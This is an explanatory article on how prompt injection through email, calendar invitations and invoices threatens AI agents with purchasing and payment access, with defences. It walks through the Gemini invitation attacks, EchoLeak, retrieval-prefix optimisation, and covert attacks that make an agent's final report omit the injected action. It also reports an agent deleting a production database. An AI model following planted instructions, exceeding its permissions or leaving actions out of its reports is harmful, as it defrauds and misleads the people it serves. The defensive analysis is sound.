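# Security risks of AI agents that manage calendars, email and supply chains

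## What these agents do and why attackers want to control them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Chatbots run on the same kind of model, which works by predicting which text comes next. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier, but an agent whose tools give it access to the company's systems can also send the reply, reschedule the delivery, place the order and queue the invoice for payment.

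Companies use agents for office work such as email and scheduling, and they have begun to try them in the supply chain, the flow of goods, orders and payments between firms. (Engineers also use "supply chain" for the components inside a program, which are more clearly called the "software supply chain.") Nearly all of these jobs involve reading emails, invitations or invoices from outside. Any text that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written is untrusted content, and a language model cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from those that a stranger has planted there. Security engineers have called the resulting attack prompt injection since 2022.

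*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. A company that gives an agent access to its supplier payments goes beyond that advice.

A hypothetical manufacturer of machine parts buys steel, fasteners and packaging from a few dozen suppliers, and its purchasing team has handed much of its routine work to an agent. The agent reads the team's shared inbox and calendar, answers ordinary email, books delivery slots at the loading dock, drafts purchase orders, updates supplier records and queues payments for the finance team.

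### One cycle of the agent

Suppose a steel supplier writes early on Tuesday that Thursday's delivery will come on Friday instead.

1. The email sets off a trigger, a condition on which the agent starts work. An employee's request or a time of day could do the same.
2. The software that surrounds the model, known as the orchestration layer, fetches what the task seems to need: the email, the earlier messages in the thread, the calendar entry for Thursday.
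3. It joins all this into one text, together with the company's standing instructions and a description of every tool on offer. This text is the model's context.
4. The model reads the context and produces either ordinary prose or a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it asks the dock schedule for free slots on Friday.
5. The orchestration layer runs the call and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole text again, now with the free slots in it, and its next call books one of them.

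The loop continues until the model produces a closing message or reaches a limit its operators set. In this case, the model drafts a confirmation to the supplier on one more pass, and the loop ends.

The model only outputs text. Conventional software turns some of that text into actions, such as changing a dock schedule, so the natural place for a check is between the two steps. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestration layer there that can validate, alter, block or run each tool call. The paper also distinguishes syntactic validity from semantic authorisation. A call is syntactically valid if it fits the tool's interface, but it is semantically authorised only if the operation, and the information in it, are permissible for that task, purpose and destination. Software routinely checks a call's form. It is much harder to establish whether someone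 with the right to request the call did so, because the call itself seldom contains enough information to tell.

The agent did all of this without help from anyone at the example company. As the company intended when it bought the agent, a message from outside started the cycle, supplied much of its text and determined its outcome.

The agent reaches the inbox, the dock schedule and the ordering system through connectors, software that lets it read from or act in other systems. Developers used to write a connector for each pairing of agent and system, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call connectors. Dong and colleagues describe MCP as a host-client-server architecture. The agent's application is the host, and it contains clients that connect to servers. Each server offers a set of tools with plain-language descriptions. These descriptions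 and the results the tools return enter the model's context, so a connector feeds text to the model as well as letting it act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this two-way link lets a tool send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The company's standing instructions, the supplier's email and the list of free slots all end up in a single sequence of tokens. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to this combining of text. Models are useful because they follow instructions in content, but they do so whether the instructions come from the operator or someone else. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection, after an older attack called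 SQL injection.

The resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection has misled people. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field such as the name box of a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a query that the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. This works because the engine handles commands and values differently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no comparable separation. Inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only a next token to predict. Developers can mark an email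 as data or train the model to give such text less weight, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection was. How far training and filters can make up for this is disputed.

Office work makes things harder still, because an agent can't simply ignore every request that arrives by email. The steel supplier's message was a request, and the agent was right to act on it. A request to move a delivery and a request to change a bank account have similar grammar and often a similar tone. They differ in who is entitled to make them, and that information is mostly absent from the text.

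An experiment by Dong and colleagues shows that models can break a written rule about sharing data. The researchers gave models invented customer profiles (age, gender, income bracket, occupation) and asked for a tool call that would prepare a product offer. The prompt also contained a policy on which of those fields the model could pass on, and a memo, like one an outsider might insert, claiming that the fields were needed for compliance or a similar reason. Combining six levels of pressure in the memo with four levels of strictness in the policy across five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models produced 120 sessions. The models broke the policy in 40 of the 90 sessions where it set a restriction, and in 8 of 30 under the strictest wording. All eight of those violations came from the Claude configurations, and the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing at that level. Each configuration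 had only 24 sessions, and a program on the researchers' own machine intercepted every call before any data was sent, so the results don't measure theft in real deployments. They do suggest that a sentence in the prompt is not a reliable control, because stricter wording made violations less likely by different amounts for different models and did not always prevent them.

Willison points out that these systems are non-deterministic, so the same malicious email may fail once and succeed later. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software, and an attacker who can send a second email loses little if the first one fails.

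### Direct and indirect injection, and their neighbours

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user and enters the hostile text themselves. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply the latest patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which erases evidence of whatever else the insider has done.

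Indirect prompt injection needs no such access. The attacker places instructions in untrusted content, and an agent that reads the content later follows them. David C illustrates this with a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. An attacker needs an account on the example company's systems for direct injection, but only the company's email address for indirect injection. The indirect form therefore dominates the discussion of agents that handle mail and invoices.

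People often confuse both with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into producing something its vendor forbids, such as a recipe for a weapon. Willison complains that developers who make this mistake dismiss injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the vendor's problem. But if an agent forwards the purchasing team's mail to a stranger, whoever connected it to the mailbox has to deal with the consequences.

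Injection also differs from an ordinary software flaw, where code departs from what its developers intended and a patch corrects it. In a successful injection, every component may be working as designed. The mail server delivered the mail, the model followed an instruction, and the connector ran a valid call with valid credentials. Dong and colleagues define their attacker as someone who compromises no software and works only through conflicting instructions. Agents have ordinary flaws too, since they run on the same machines and networks as other software, and an attacker may well use one kind of weakness to exploit the other.

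Agents can also cause damage through their own mistakes, with no attacker involved. In *Agentic Security*, a talk for the software-security group OWASP, Sotiropoulos (2026) recounts how a coding agent at the software firm Replit generated a maintenance task that nobody had given it and ran a command that deleted a production database. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical case of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. To a finance team, a wrong payment looks the same whether an attacker or a misreading caused it, and tighter permissions limit the damage in both cases. But mistakes are untargeted and usually happen once, whereas an attacker can choose the largest invoice of the month and the account that receives the payment, then try again if the attempt fails.

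### What the example company has handed over

The table lists the agent's permissions. The middle column matters most because it shows how far removed the sources the agent reads can be from the company's own staff.

| Permission | Who can write what the agent reads | What misuse would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared inbox | Anyone who knows or guesses the address | Prices, contracts, password-reset messages |
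| Answer mail from the company's address | The same strangers, whose messages prompt the replies | A way to send private data out; false messages from a genuine address |
| Read and edit the team calendar | Colleagues, and anyone who can send an invitation | Names, places and times of meetings; cancelled or altered appointments |
| Book delivery slots | Suppliers and hauliers, through messages and booking notes | A blocked dock, a missed delivery, an idle production line |
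| Draft purchase orders | Suppliers, through quotations and catalogues; staff, through requests | Unneeded goods, inflated prices, orders to a sham supplier |
| Update supplier records | Suppliers, and anyone who can pass for one | The attacker's bank account in place of the supplier's |
| Queue payments | Anyone who can submit an invoice | Money in the attacker's account |

An attacker can use an agent's access to email to interfere with its supply-chain work. Each supplier has a master record, which includes the bank account the company pays. If one email leads the agent to change that account, the attacker need not write again for the company to pay every later invoice from the real supplier into the wrong account, even though the invoices and the goods are genuine.

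Controlling an agent can be useful to an attacker even when the agent can only draft an order for a person to approve, because that person often relies on the agent's account of the draft. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, when the check relied on a false entry that an attacker had planted in its memory. A finance employee reads the assurance and approves the fraudulent payment, so the agent doesn't need the power to make payments itself.

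### Why an attacker would want this agent

Without the agent, an attacker would have to break into the mailbox, calendar, ordering system and payment queue one at a time. The agent is connected to all of them and holds their access tokens, credentials that let whoever has them use a service within stated permissions. Companies often make those permissions broader than necessary. The Australian guidance mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

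Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that an outsider induces to use it on the outsider's behalf. The agencies' guidance works through another hypothetical case, close to the example company's. An organisation lets an agent run procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Investigators start late because no alert goes off and the audit log shows only a trusted agent doing what looks like routine work.

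A hijacked agent can be hard to detect because monitoring software flags departures from normal activity, and a purchasing agent normally reads strangers' mail, changes records and moves money. A stolen employee password tends to show up as a login from an odd place or at an odd hour, whereas an agent following an injected instruction works from its usual account and server.

Engineers can fix this confusion in a conventional program by making the deputy check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably attribute an instruction to a party. A risk assessment should therefore assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and identify the worst outcome. The right-hand column of the table shows that outcome for the example company. David C adds that if the company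 cannot tolerate it, a language model may be a poor choice for the job.

### The lethal trifecta, and theft that needs no exit

Willison's 2025 essay offers a simpler test, now a common shorthand among developers. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it, collecting private data and sending it where the attacker can read it. Engineers call this last step exfiltration.

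The outward channel can be hard to spot. Besides sending email, an agent can leak stolen text by loading an image from the attacker's server with the text included in the web address, or by displaying a similar link that a user clicks. A single tool can also meet all the conditions. Willison describes an MCP connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store code, that could read public comments from anyone, open private code stores, and publish changes where outsiders would see them. The example company's mail connector meets them too, because the inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and the reply function can send data out.

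The essay names 14 products in which he had seen such attacks work, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Most were weaknesses that researchers found and reported, so the list is evidence of how easily the attack works but not of how often criminals use it. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out, which left the model as easy to manipulate as before. A vendor can also close only the channels in its own product. A customer who connects one firm's mail connector to another firm's web tool, as MCP encourages, may open a new channel that neither firm has tested.

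Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. This is sound protection against data theft but hard to follow, because an agent that handles mail meets two of the conditions as soon as it opens the inbox. Willison offers the trifecta only as an account of how data gets stolen, not as a complete test of safety. Even if the example company's agent had no outward channel, and so could not send mail or load images, a forged supplier notice could still lead it to change the supplier's bank account on record. The company's own payment run would then send the money to the attacker. This attack requires only untrusted content and an agent with the authority to act on it, so the attacker does not need to read private data or receive a reply.

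An attacker who controls one of these agents could make it order ten thousand unneeded brackets, cancel a delivery that a production line depends on, or delete records. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests such as clearing out old items. An attacker's input gets the agent to treat current records as old, and it deletes them. Forged changes of bank details were costing companies money well before agents existed, so the criminals who would exploit agents already have the rest of their operation in place.

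### How many companies run such agents

Estimates of AI adoption vary so much that a figure is close to useless without its method. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several American surveys from late 2025, one of which put AI adoption at 18% and another at 78%. The 18% figure is the share of firms that had adopted AI, with each firm counted equally. The 78% figure weights firms by employment, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. Both figures cover AI of any kind, not just agents.

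The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey asked separately about experimenting and piloting, so these shares exclude companies that are only trying agents. The figures rely on respondents' beliefs about their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

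The shares are much smaller for any single business function. According to the McKinsey figures in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 5% of respondents report scaling agents in supply chain or inventory management, and 5% in strategy and corporate finance. Respondents in advanced manufacturing, the industry closest to the example company's, are the most likely to use agents in the supply chain.

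A much larger survey by the United States Census Bureau found a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those the Bureau approached. About 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Sourcing and distribution were among the functions least likely to use it. AI was much more common in office work. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% listed writing or editing as a task and 47% listed document analysis. These figures don't separate agents from other AI, but firms that use no AI in sourcing can't be using AI agents there.

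Much higher figures circulate, but they tend to include pilots. The consultancy The Hackett Group reports that 56% of procurement organisations have "deployed" agentic AI, counting both pilots and large-scale implementations. BriefGlance's *Procurement AI Adoption Accelerates, but Scale Remains Limited*, a summary of the same study, puts large-scale use of AI of any kind at 12%. If both figures describe the same respondents, at most about a fifth of those deployments can be large-scale. The gap is similar in inventory planning, where 15% of organisations had implemented AI for advanced inventory optimisation and 68% were piloting it, according to The Hackett Group's *Supply Chain AI Adoption Becomes Pervasive as Cost and Modernization Pressures Intensify* (2026).

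Vendors expect the pilots to lead to wider adoption. Gartner (2026), a research firm whose clients include the software makers, estimates that 5% of enterprises with supply-chain software had adopted its agentic features in 2025 and predicts that 60% will have done so by 2030. But when Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025, only 17% of their organisations were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI.

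For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and kept data on the 86 systems that were in production or in pilots with real users. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. They recruited largely through conferences and professional networks, and they warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of prevalence. In their sample, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 52% served the company's own employees. Several teams said they had deliberately started with internal users because errors do less harm there and someone is around to notice them.

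That caution helps less against injection than against mistakes. An agent that serves only the purchasing team still reads mail from everyone who writes to that team. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 15 could work without anyone waiting for the answer, and some ran in hourly or overnight batches. Ten steps also leave plenty of room for an attack. At the example company, an agent can open an email and change a supplier's bank account in two steps.

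## Attacks through calendar invitations and email

Anyone who has the purchasing team's email address can write to the example company's agent. Unlike an ordinary email, a calendar invitation can also add an event to the recipient's calendar, in some cases before anyone has looked at it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) explains that Google Calendar can show invitations from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only once the user has responded to the invitation by email. Under the first setting, a stranger can place text on any day of the user's calendar, where it stays until someone deletes it.

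The agent may also read text that no person sees. An email often contains the same message twice, in HTML (the formatting language of web pages) and in plain text, and mail programs normally display the HTML. Daniel Rapp, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, describes recent attacks in which the two versions were completely different and the plain text contained a prompt injection. Calendar events can also contain text that users don't see. A day view usually shows little more than a title and a time, but Google's Gemini assistant also parses the attendees and the description, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) points out that whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email, so the same message can be harmless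 at one company and dangerous at another.

An attacker can exploit even an assistant that can only summarise mail. Marco Figueroa described such an attack through 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. His email turned Gemini's summary of it in Gmail into a phishing message, TechSpot reports. A recipient might ignore the email itself but trust the summary, because it comes from a tool they chose to use. Apollo Raines, a developer whom Arntz quotes, says that people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistant.

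### An invitation to a Gemini assistant

Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using their own accounts, and reported the results to Google in February 2025. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send a message, an invitation or a shared file, but who has no inside knowledge of Gemini, no special hardware and no expertise in machine learning. They put their instructions to Gemini in event titles and email subject lines.

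Gemini is a hierarchy of agents. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and phone functions. Google had restricted this arrangement so that only the orchestrator could start another agent, and so that it received each agent's output without the rest of that agent's context. The attack worked within those restrictions:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title, and the event appears in the victim's calendar.
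2. The victim asks the assistant what meetings are coming up. The orchestrator calls the calendar agent, which fetches the events.
3. The calendar agent returns the list, including the attacker's title, so the planted text enters the orchestrator's context.
4. The text tells the assistant to do nothing yet, and to act when the user next types an everyday word such as "thanks".
5. The victim thanks the assistant, and the orchestrator calls a different agent, for example the one that controls the windows.

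The delay gets the attack past the ban on one agent starting another. By the time the windows open, the calendar agent has finished, and the orchestrator makes the call itself in response to a genuine message from the user. Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack because it requires the victim to act, but only in a way that people do several times a day.

The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each.

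| Class | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: the planted text changes replies in one conversation | Abusive speech (high); promotion of an investment (medium); a phishing link (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning: the text persists in the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse: the agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
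| Automatic agent invocation: text that one agent read sets off another agent | Opening windows (critical); switching on a boiler (high); switching lights on or off (high) |
| Automatic app invocation: the assistant opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium); locating the user (high); leaking meeting titles (very high); leaking email subjects (critical); streaming video of the user over Zoom (critical); a self-spreading email worm (critical) |

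The paper supports three of these attacks with other results and describes no separate experiments for them. The phishing link is a variation on the investment promotion, the worm is an extension of the email leak, and another researcher had already demonstrated the disinformation attack. The researchers did carry out the leak of meeting titles from start to finish, using two invitations. One made the assistant write the titles into a web address, and the other made it open the address. The researchers' server then received the titles of six meetings.

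The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats it lists are rated that high, which is 71%. The paper may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since the researchers delivered it by both invitation and email. That would make 11 of 15, or 73%.

The two-point gap matters less than what the rating measures. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that an attack requires. Nearly all the attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". None of the six is a measured success rate, so the paper shows that the attacks can work and are easy to attempt, but not how often Gemini followed the planted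 text.

Nassi and colleagues also assume in their ratings that the victim is a private individual at home. They rate the operational damage from a deleted meeting as minor because the user can easily restore it. At the example company, the deleted entry might be Friday's steel delivery, and the team might not notice until the lorry arrives at an occupied dock. An open window, which they rate as critical, would matter much less there.

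### What Google changed, and the flaw that followed

Google asked for 90 days to deploy fixes. In a statement for the paper, it called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had run them against its live products. It also described its fixes. Gemini now asks the user to approve potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or a connected device. Google improved the filter that removes suspicious web addresses, which the attacks had used to leak data through the browser, and added a classifier to detect malicious instructions in incoming content. It then reran the original attacks and many variations internally, and reports that the defences stopped them.

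These changes make it harder for planted text to get in and limit what it can do once there. A title that gets past the classifier still enters the orchestrator's context as before. Nassi and colleagues estimate that their recommended defences would lower every risk to medium or below, but these only partly overlap with what Google deployed. Nobody tested the estimate by attacking the defended system. They assumed that an attacker facing these defences would need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of them and months of preparation, which lowers the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely".

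In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed another way to get data out of Google Calendar through Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its description field. The instructions take effect only when the victim asks Gemini an innocent question about the day's schedule, which makes Gemini load all the relevant events, including the attacker's. Gemini then follows the instructions, summarises the victim's private meetings and creates a new event with the summary in its description. Dataconomy (2026) reports that the attacker could read the summary simply by opening the new event.

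The attack uses no web address, so a filter for suspicious links would not detect it. The data leaves through the calendar's ordinary function for creating events, which many users would want an assistant to have. Nassi and colleagues had recommended that once one of an agent's tools has run, the assistant should ask the user before any further tool call. That rule would have interrupted the attack between reading the calendar and writing to it. Google had introduced confirmations for risky operations the year before, but Gemini still created the event. SiliconANGLE says the flaw has now been mitigated. Google says it keeps looking for new attack routes, partly through specialist teams that simulate attackers, and updates its defences as it finds them.

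EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a poisoned email that exfiltrated sensitive data without direct interaction with the user. The paper calls it a real-world incident, but an entry in the register records that a flaw existed and doesn't show that criminals used it.

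The Gemini attacks required the victim to ask about their meetings. The example company's agent starts work when an email arrives, so it is closer to EchoLeak in this respect. Nassi and colleagues expected attacks on this kind of software, which automatically runs a model on whatever it receives.

### Getting the planted message into the model's context

A malicious email has no effect if the model never reads it. An assistant with access to years of mail can't fit all of it into its context, so it searches for the few messages that seem relevant to the question. Chang and colleagues argue that earlier research mostly skipped this search, for example by making the malicious email the latest one and having the test user ask about the latest email.

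Such searches usually rely on an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system embeds the user's question, compares it with every stored message and gives the language model the best few matches. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

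The researchers tested this on 11 standard document collections, on topics such as news, finance and science, and gave the model the five best matches. When they planted an ordinary malicious text and asked natural questions, the search never retrieved it. Retrieval is an obstacle for the attacker because an instruction to forward a password file, for example, has little in common with a question about travel expenses, and thousands of legitimate documents match the question better.

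Chang and colleagues overcame this obstacle by splitting the planted text into the instructions and a short string of tokens placed before them to make the whole text resemble the expected question. If *q* is the question, *D* the instructions and *E* the embedding model, the attacker looks for a prefix *x* that maximizes sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* followed by *D*)). Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers generated random prefixes in batches, scored them through the embedding service, and drew each new batch mostly from what the best ones had in common. The attacker needs no access to the victim's mail or to the inner workings of the embedding model.

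As few as ten tokens were enough to raise retrieval to nearly 100% across the 11 collections and eight embedding models, at a cost of as little as $0.21 per target question on OpenAI's embedding models. The researchers then ran the whole attack in a simulated office where several agents worked together. A user asked for a summary of the emails on a topic that many genuine messages already covered. In about 80% of trials, one poisoned email led GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to run a script that sent out SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines.

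Each prefix is made for one question, so the attacker still has to guess the question. The attacker must also be able to query the embedding model that the victim's system uses. Guessing is fairly easy for a purchasing team, because someone there will ask about late deliveries or the current price of steel, and prefixes are cheap enough that an attacker can prepare for dozens of questions.

How much this obstacle protects a company depends on how its agent finds text. An assistant that searches an archive by similarity will probably pass over a crude injection. An agent that opens each email as it arrives, as the example company's does, will read it, so the set-up that Chang and colleagues criticise as idealised is realistic for that company. Calendars are also exposed, because an assistant that looks up Thursday's meetings selects events by date, and the sender of an invitation chooses the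 date.

### Whether the user finds out

After an agent has acted on planted text, the user might still notice, for instance because the agent reports having changed a supplier's bank account when the user only asked for a new delivery slot. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies how often this happens. It splits the attack success rate, which counts every case in which the agent carries out the injected task, into a rate of overt successes, where the agent's final message reveals the action, and a rate of covert successes, where it doesn't.

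The researchers ran their tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and paired user tasks with injected ones in 949 combinations. They used a language model to classify whether each final message revealed the attack, and checked its classifications against a second model and human labels.

To find out what separates overt from covert cases, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 runs in which existing attacks had succeeded against four models. The order of events explained much of the difference. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent went straight from the injected action to its final message. In 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task first. The final message tends to describe whatever the agent did last, so an agent that finishes with the user's task tends to report on that task, and leaving out the injected action need not be deliberate.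 Roughly three in ten runs in each group did not follow this pattern.

An attacker can exploit this by telling the agent to return to the user's request after carrying out the injected task. The researchers built such an attack, and its covert success rate was 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack, depending on the model. Adding the same instruction to older attacks raised their covert success rates by up to 23.71 points. The new attack also outperformed the earlier ones under each of the five defences the researchers tested.

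At the example company, the agent could read the steel supplier's message, follow a hidden instruction to change a bank account, book the new slot and report that the delivery will now come on Friday at ten. That report would be accurate but would leave out the account change. The change would still appear in the supplier record and in any log of tool calls. The study did not count these records as disclosure, so "covert" here means hidden from someone who reads only the agent's reply, as a busy purchasing team probably does most of the time.

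### What attackers have actually sent

Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described so far, and they either targeted their own accounts or simulated offices, or reported the flaws to the vendor. Criminals have begun to send such messages too, but there is less evidence about them, especially about whether their attacks work.

The most relevant case is a phishing campaign that Barracuda, an email security firm, described on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the campaign targeted the reader and the reader's AI assistant in the same message. The sample Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence because it had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. It contained a password-protected attachment for the reader,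 with the password in the message, and hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent if the reader had passed over the email.

In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to falsely list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action. An employee who sees that item at the top of the morning's list may make the change themselves. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report mentions no victim and no diverted payment.

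Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside benign-looking emails, so the October campaign is not the first of its kind. Hidden text is a poor measure of how common such prompts are, because spammers also use it for other purposes. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) covers more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that used it to get past conventional filters. IT Brew reports on phishing emails padded with an Adidas newsletter or a whole romance novel in a font too small for people to read, apparently so that an AI filter would judge them harmless. The analyst in that report had seen a few dozen cases in a week, but had not seen the trick work.

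The sender's intent can be unclear even when an email's hidden text looks like a prompt. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes an analyst who in August 2025 found a phishing email whose hidden text seemed designed to tie up the AI tools security teams use to sort alerts. The analyst could not rule out that the text was meaningless filler or a false flag.

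Prompt injections are easier to study on public web pages, which browsing agents read, than in email inboxes, which only mail providers can search at scale. For a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reports. Many matches were false alarms because they came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

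Most of what remained seemed to be individual website owners running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained commands telling AI assistants to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. It did not find site owners using the more advanced methods from recent research. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* also quotes Google as reporting that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

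A relative increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, and a search for known patterns will miss a new or well-disguised attack. The scan also left out social media and could not cover email, where an attacker can write a message that only one purchasing team sees. Scanning pages also cannot show whether any agent followed the instructions on them. Still, if criminals were making good money from crude injections on public websites, a search this large would probably have found more than pranks.

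In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of documented victims of prompt injection at only a handful. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks and has no obvious reason to understate them. The true number could be higher, because covert successes would not be counted. The record suggests that criminals are actively trying out prompt injection by email, but that it has so far caused much smaller losses than ordinary email fraud.

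### Protections for mail and calendars

The easiest measure is to stop the calendar from adding strangers' invitations. Google Calendar's option for known senders does this, but Nassi and colleagues note that earlier contact by email or calendar may be enough to make a sender known. An attacker might therefore ask the purchasing team for a quotation and send the invitation after someone has replied. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox already counts as a known sender. Google warns users that the option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues think this could discourage people from choosing it.

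The stricter option adds an event only after the user has responded to the invitation. It suits a purchasing team better because the person who responds has at least had a chance to look at the title and sender. But an agent that also reads the inbox will still encounter the invitation there, so incoming mail needs safeguards too. The agent also must not be allowed to accept invitations itself, or it could add events without the user's review.

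Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters from email before it reaches an AI system. It also recommends that security tools check for differences between the displayed message and its source. A simple version would give the model only the text that a person would see, and hold back any email whose HTML and plain-text versions disagree. Raines, the developer whom Arntz quotes, supports stripping hidden content but calls it an arms race, because each new way of encoding text opens a new gap. Stripping hidden content also doesn't stop visible instructions. The attacks by Nassi and colleagues, for example, used event titles, which any user could have read. Detectors that look for the wording of an injection target these visible instructions, with mixed results.

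A company can also limit what the agent reads. To book a delivery slot, the example company's agent needs the supplier's name, the order number and the proposed time. If conventional software copies those from the invitation into fixed fields and discards the title and description, any instructions a stranger wrote there never enter the agent's context. The agent would also miss useful details, such as a haulier's note that the lorry needs a side-loading bay, unless the form had a field for them. That seems acceptable for routine bookings, and a person can handle the unusual ones.

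An agent's reply can omit what it did, so the team also needs a record that the model doesn't write. The orchestration layer can list the tool calls it has run and show them beside the reply. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users about every completed operation and offering a way to reverse it. They also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to spot the attack in time. An undo button works well for a deleted meeting or a moved delivery slot, but it can't recall an email that has already reached the attacker, so sending mail and sharing events with outsiders need a check beforehand.

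## Attacks on agents that buy, reorder and pay

The example company sells pump brackets, each shipped with a kit of fasteners that the company buys for $12. In an ordinary week it sells 500 brackets and reorders 500 kits. The agent reads the sales record, compares suppliers, drafts the order, tracks the delivery and queues the payment. Each step relies on figures or documents from other people, some of whom would gain by falsifying them.

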